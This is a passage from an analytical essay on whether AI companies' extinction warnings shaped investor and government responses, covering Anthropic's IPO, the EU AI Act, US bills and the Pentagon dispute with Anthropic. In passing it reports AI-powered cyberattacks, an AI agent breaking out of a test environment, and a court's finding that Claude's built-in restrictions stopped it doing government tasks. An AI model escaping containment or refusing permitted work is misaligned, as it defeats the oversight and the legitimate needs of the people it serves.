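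Index funds could not have responded to a warning, because they buy the shares on a published list in proportion to each company's size, without judging its prospects. Reuters cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Other investors may have bought early because they knew the index funds would have to buy later.

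The higher price isn't evidence of a response to the warning either. Anthropic left the price range blank in the prospectus it filed in October, so it must have filled it in after the warning was public. The rise from that range to $83 reflects something the company and its banks learned afterwards, most likely how many orders investors had placed.

The same forecast can support both a warning and a sales pitch. DMNews quotes the safety campaigner Max Tegmark, who accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while telling prospective investors that it was their "competitive advantage". Mowshowitz read the prospectus and found that Anthropic's plan depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. An investor attracted by this plan has accepted much of what the warning assumes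 about the technology, but may not have been persuaded by the warning, since the plan also forecasts self-improving AI but not extinction.

### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, even though US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day, as Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The rise was ordinary for a new share. Since 1980, new US shares have risen by almost a fifth on average on their first day. These rises are usually a result of the share sale and not a response to that day's news, because underwriters generally set the price below what they expect the shares to trade at, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) explains.

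The gain also went only to investors who had received shares at $83. The first public trade was at $111.50, and within about half an hour the price was close to $97, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The price then moved as follows:

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
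|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | −9% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 4 December | about $120 | about +45% |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) gives the figures for 24 November, and *Fortune* reported the recovery in December.

On 24 November, Inquisitr wrote that the cause of that day's fall in Anthropic's shares was not clear. Reuters pointed to a wider sell-off of technology shares, worries about the cost of computing and rising interest rates. Nvidia had just had its worst week since 2008. It recovered strongly on 23 November after bringing back Jensen Huang as chief executive, but Anthropic's shares did not rise with it. Dina (2026) adds in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that the company was worth about 40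 times its sales over the previous year. Peter Andersen, a fund manager, said the offering, like most others, "probably came in overpriced".

Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price on the second day of trading in 2012, and SpaceX's did so about a month after its June 2026 share sale, Dina notes. Neither company had warned that its product might threaten humanity, so such a warning is not needed to explain a fall of this kind.

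The prospectus did not change between 19 November and 4 December, while the share price fell by about a third from its opening level and then rose by more than half from its lowest point. An unchanged warning cannot explain such large swings. It could still have raised or lowered the price somewhat throughout, but a chart of daily prices would not show a steady effect.

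## How governments responded, from 2023 to 2026

Officials usually have to explain their decisions in ways that investors do not. They give reasons for a bill when they introduce it, and a court can make them produce the documents behind a decision. Their reasons may be incomplete or insincere, but comparing them with the order of events helps show which officials acted because of a warning and which only repeated it or would have acted anyway.

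### The extinction statement in Europe

Von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, was the most prominent official to repeat the extinction statement of May 2023. She read all 22 words to the European Parliament that September in the *2023 State of the Union Address*. Extinction was the only specific danger from AI she named in that part of the speech. She then asked legislators to adopt the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI, as soon as possible, and called for an international panel on AI modelled on the one that reviews climate science.

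Official language had changed. A White House report of October 2016 mentioned that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct, so Kayser-Bril slightly overstates the change in saying that earlier US and EU documents never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. But the report concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, whereas von der Leyen called the threats "very real".

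Kayser-Bril sees the speech as a success for the industry, because von der Leyen went on to praise the voluntary rules that seven American companies had accepted, and later pushed to weaken the AI Act. However, she called for the Act to be adopted quickly between the quotation and the praise. She also wanted companies in Europe to follow the Act's principles voluntarily "before it comes into force", so she presented voluntary rules as a stopgap rather than a substitute for the law.

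Work on immediate harms also continued. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In September 2023, von der Leyen used a warning about extinction to argue for the law, although most of it dealt with other risks. Negotiators agreed on the final version that December. It bans most software that infers people's emotions at work or school, sets requirements for hiring software and makes companies label deepfakes.

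The final Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for the developers of the most powerful ones. The Commission's original proposal had nothing like it. EU governments added rules for general-purpose AI to their draft in December 2022, and a parliamentary committee approved its own version in mid-May 2023. Both steps came before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have started the work, though it may have strengthened support for the chapter.

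Bareis and colleagues also see the statement's influence in the 2024 appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a signatory, to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models. The appointment gave someone who fears extinction a real say in the code's details, but legislators had already passed the law that it would put into practice.

The Commission did propose loosening the AI Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, by postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect that August. Someone who believes the distraction hypothesis could reasonably point out that the rules the Commission proposed to delay were those on immediate harms.

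Officials gave other reasons for the delay, including unfinished technical standards and European companies' difficulty competing. In the 2023 speech, von der Leyen had also announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on competitiveness. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. His call explains the delay more directly than anything executives had said about extinction.

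### A summit and two institutes

Britain responded to the statement within days. In early June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park that November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and also mentioned bias and privacy. Britain and the United States both announced plans for AI safety institutes to test frontier models.

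The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding. The government announced that money in April 2023, before the extinction statement appeared, so the statement did not prompt it. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, six days before the statement, and what they told him in private may have mattered more than the statement they signed. The statement is more likely to have influenced the summit, because a meeting about catastrophic risks could succeed only if other governments thought the subject respectable, and the statement's organisers aimed to make it so.

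Neither the British nor the American AI safety institute could stop a company from releasing a model. This suited governments that wanted expertise without a fight over licensing, and companies that preferred testing to bans. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That year both countries removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

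The Trump administration's actions in 2025 suggest that existential risk was not at the centre of American policy, although Bareis and colleagues say that the administration's ties with technology billionaires helped to put it there. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for a decade, was then one of Trump's closest advisers, which suggests that a worried ally in government is not enough to produce regulation.

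### Altman's changing position on licences

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that government intervention "will be critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful AI (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). He also endorsed licences for some models at the hearing. Two years later, when senators asked him how licensing would affect America's chances of winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025, *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*).

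The circumstances had changed too, as Republicans now controlled the Senate and the hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave joined Altman in asking for a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Transcript*.

Altman still described AI as extremely powerful, but he no longer asked for licensing. In his written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

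*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the prevailing mood. If so, officials were influencing what executives said as well as being influenced by it. A researcher who found that executives' warnings and officials' support for regulation rose and fell together could easily misjudge which was affecting the other.

The change fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out competitors. Protection from competition would have been worth more in 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released an open-weight model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best. OpenAI may have decided that waiting for approval would cost it more than it would earn from keeping rivals out, but that would mean the supposed strategy had failed within two years.

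By September 2026 Altman had partly returned to supporting government oversight. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model "a productive process" and said that working with governments would matter more as AI improved. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for its hacking ability. A voluntary review lets officials examine a dangerous model but not forbid its release, so Altman could support it without withdrawing what he had said in 2025.

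### Who supported the actual bills

Three measures from 2024 and 2025 allow a rough test of the regulatory capture explanation:

| Measure | Positions of frontier AI companies and their leaders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it. | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
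| A ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Amodei opposed it publicly. | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| SB 53, a California law on transparency and safety | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead. | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |

SB 1047 has the clearest connection to the extinction statement. Bareis and colleagues write that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, helped draft the bill. Altman and Hassabis signed the statement, but their companies opposed the bill. They may have feared extinction but thought the bill was a bad way to prevent it, or they may have found it easier to sign a statement than to accept a legal duty. Neither explanation fits the idea that they used fear to get the law passed.

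These bills mainly burdened large developers rather than their smaller rivals. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the heavier duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it focused on the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of the explanation, that a company can support a mild law in the hope of avoiding a strict one. Anthropic supported SB 1047 only after legislators had dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes of this kind, and they made the bill easier for every large developer, including Anthropic, to accept.

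In October 2025, David Sacks responded to Clark's essay by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering. Two months later, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The essay gave Sacks an occasion to defend this policy but cannot have caused it, because the administration's allies had been trying to block such laws since the spring.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

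The most severe action any American official took against a frontier AI company began with a disagreement over contract terms. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

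In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei defended these by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about ordinary Americans. He also aired the disagreement publicly, calling in a January 2026 essay for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

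The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin points out, the second threat implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its supplier a risk.

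Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Trump complained that a left-wing company was trying to dictate how the military fights, and Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations. Neither mentioned extinction or nuclear weapons. Hegseth came closest when he referred to the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on existential risk.

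The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, one of Hegseth's under secretaries. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also objected that the company's terms were stricter than the law and that it had become "increasingly hostile" through the press.

Officials reacted very differently to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public five weeks later because of its hacking ability. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model.

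The warning about Mythos came with plenty of official attention, but the agencies responded mainly by obtaining the model. They had good reasons to do this apart from the warning, since Anthropic was offering free help with securing important software. Lin noted that the government never explained why it wanted to work on such projects with a company it called an intolerable risk.

### Two courts, two answers

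Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled mostly in its favour, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only their claim that they could not trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that claim. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

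On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas explained the majority's reasons in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The court concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

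The difference is partly due to the wording of the laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Under the second law, the government therefore did not have to treat Anthropic as an enemy.

The judges also disagreed about the role of Anthropic's public statements. Lin found that officials had punished the company for its criticism. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Neither judge attributed the officials' actions to Anthropic's warnings about extinction.

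Anthropic's statements about its product did matter, however. In describing how the company limits what Claude will do, Katsas cited Amodei's description of training it to have an "identity, character, values, and personality". An investor might find that description reassuring or odd, but a general could take it as a warning that the software may refuse an order.

The judges used the weapons framing mainly as a reason to leave military decisions to the military. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference in how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a conflict. Katsas later wrote that the technology's power was "obvious", and described how Claude might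 choose and attack a target by itself. But the fear that a supplier might alter its product would apply equally to ordinary software, such as accounting software.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

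### Can a private company control a weapon?

Commentators made a much broader argument than the Pentagon did. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, started from Amodei's own comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. In a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. In this view, a state's power determines what it can do, and nuclear weapons limit even the United States, so if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, no government will let a company decide how to use it.

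This is mainly a prediction about how states behave, but others argued that the state would also be right. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* points out, following Thompson, that Americans elected their government, not Amodei. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* adds that a democratic state is accountable to all its people, whereas a company exists to compete and make a profit. The venture capital firm a16z, an OpenAI investor, imagined a company called McBombalds that keeps its own nuclear arsenal and assures everyone that its executives can be trusted.

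The argument has some force against Amodei, who cannot easily compare chips with nuclear weapons when he wants export controls and then expect the government to treat Claude as ordinary software. But the argument explains the Pentagon's conduct less well. If AI were too powerful for private companies to control, the government should have taken control of every frontier developer. Instead, the Pentagon quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which Siegler takes as a sign that the quarrel was a fairly ordinary culture clash.

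Anthropic also had much less control than McBombalds. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Its two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court worried about what Anthropic might build into a future model, which is a real form of influence but not comparable to owning an arsenal.

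The podcast host Rob Wiblin responds to the appeal to democracy by saying that people may judge a decision by its likely outcome as well as by who has the right to make it. Someone can think that elected officials should generally control the military and still object to a company helping them watch millions of voters. Congress could settle part of the disagreement by passing a law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

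Hegseth may privately have agreed with Thompson, since the complaint about veto power is also about who decides. But Amodei's best-known nuclear comparison, his Davos remark about North Korea, cannot have started the contract dispute, because he made it in January 2026, several months after the dispute began.

### Hacks, warnings and a proposed ban

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on superintelligence. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the call followed "a string of AI-powered cyberattacks". Sanders said that frightening new stories about companies losing control of their technology appeared almost every day. Jacob Coxon's warning cannot have prompted the proposal, because he did not resign from Anthropic until 8 September.

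The lawmakers published their bill on 23 September. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- prohibit anyone from developing AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place;
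- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty";
- commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad, including through export controls.

Sanders and Casar note that the prison term is similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This is one of the few places where the nuclear comparison has shaped the details of a bill and not only the speeches about it. The bill's definition of superintelligence is also wide enough that it could cover models already on sale, which some people would say match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

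The hacks explain the timing of the proposal well, but not its content. After an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, a legislator might ask for better test environments or make developers liable for the damage. A ban on superintelligence makes sense only to someone who sees the hack as an early sign of something much worse, an idea that came from people who had warned about loss of control for years. Campaigners had collected signatures for a similar ban in October 2025 but had not persuaded Congress to act. The hacks seem to have created an opportunity to propose a ban again.

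Later warnings may have helped the bill gain supporters. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." These endorsements are difficult to explain as marketing or regulatory capture, because the bill would outlaw what the employees' own companies were trying to build.

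*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) notes that technology chiefs urged the United Nations to act on the same day Sanders unveiled the bill, though they did not necessarily support the bill itself. Appealing to the UN is less risky for a company than supporting a bill that would halt its main project, particularly when international agreement is unlikely to come soon.

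The bill's sponsors were concerned about superintelligence but also worked on immediate harms. Both had warned about job losses, and Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to data centre construction. This is evidence against a strict version of the distraction hypothesis, though two outspoken critics of the industry may have more energy for the subject than the average legislator. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

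### From "hoax" to task force

Trump first responded publicly to the September warnings on 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned. He called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

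The task force shows that the White House was paying attention, but it is weak evidence that Trump had come to believe the warnings. By then AI models had broken into several organisations' systems, polls showed large majorities in favour of safety standards, and midterm elections were a month away. Any of these could have prompted the announcement. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump saw AI more as a matter of national security than of consumer protection or public safety.

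Trump's later remarks fit that interpretation. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In ten weeks he had accepted that AI was dangerous enough to need a task force, but his opposition to strict rules had hardly changed.

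### Suing over a slowdown

Warnings also created a legal problem for the companies. On 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. They complained that such an agreement would give customers worse AI models for their money.

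US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not generally prohibit competitors from holding the same opinion or asking the government for regulation. The subscribers would therefore need evidence that the companies had made an agreement. All of the companies kept releasing new models, which would weaken that claim.

The suit could still make executives more careful about what they say. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.
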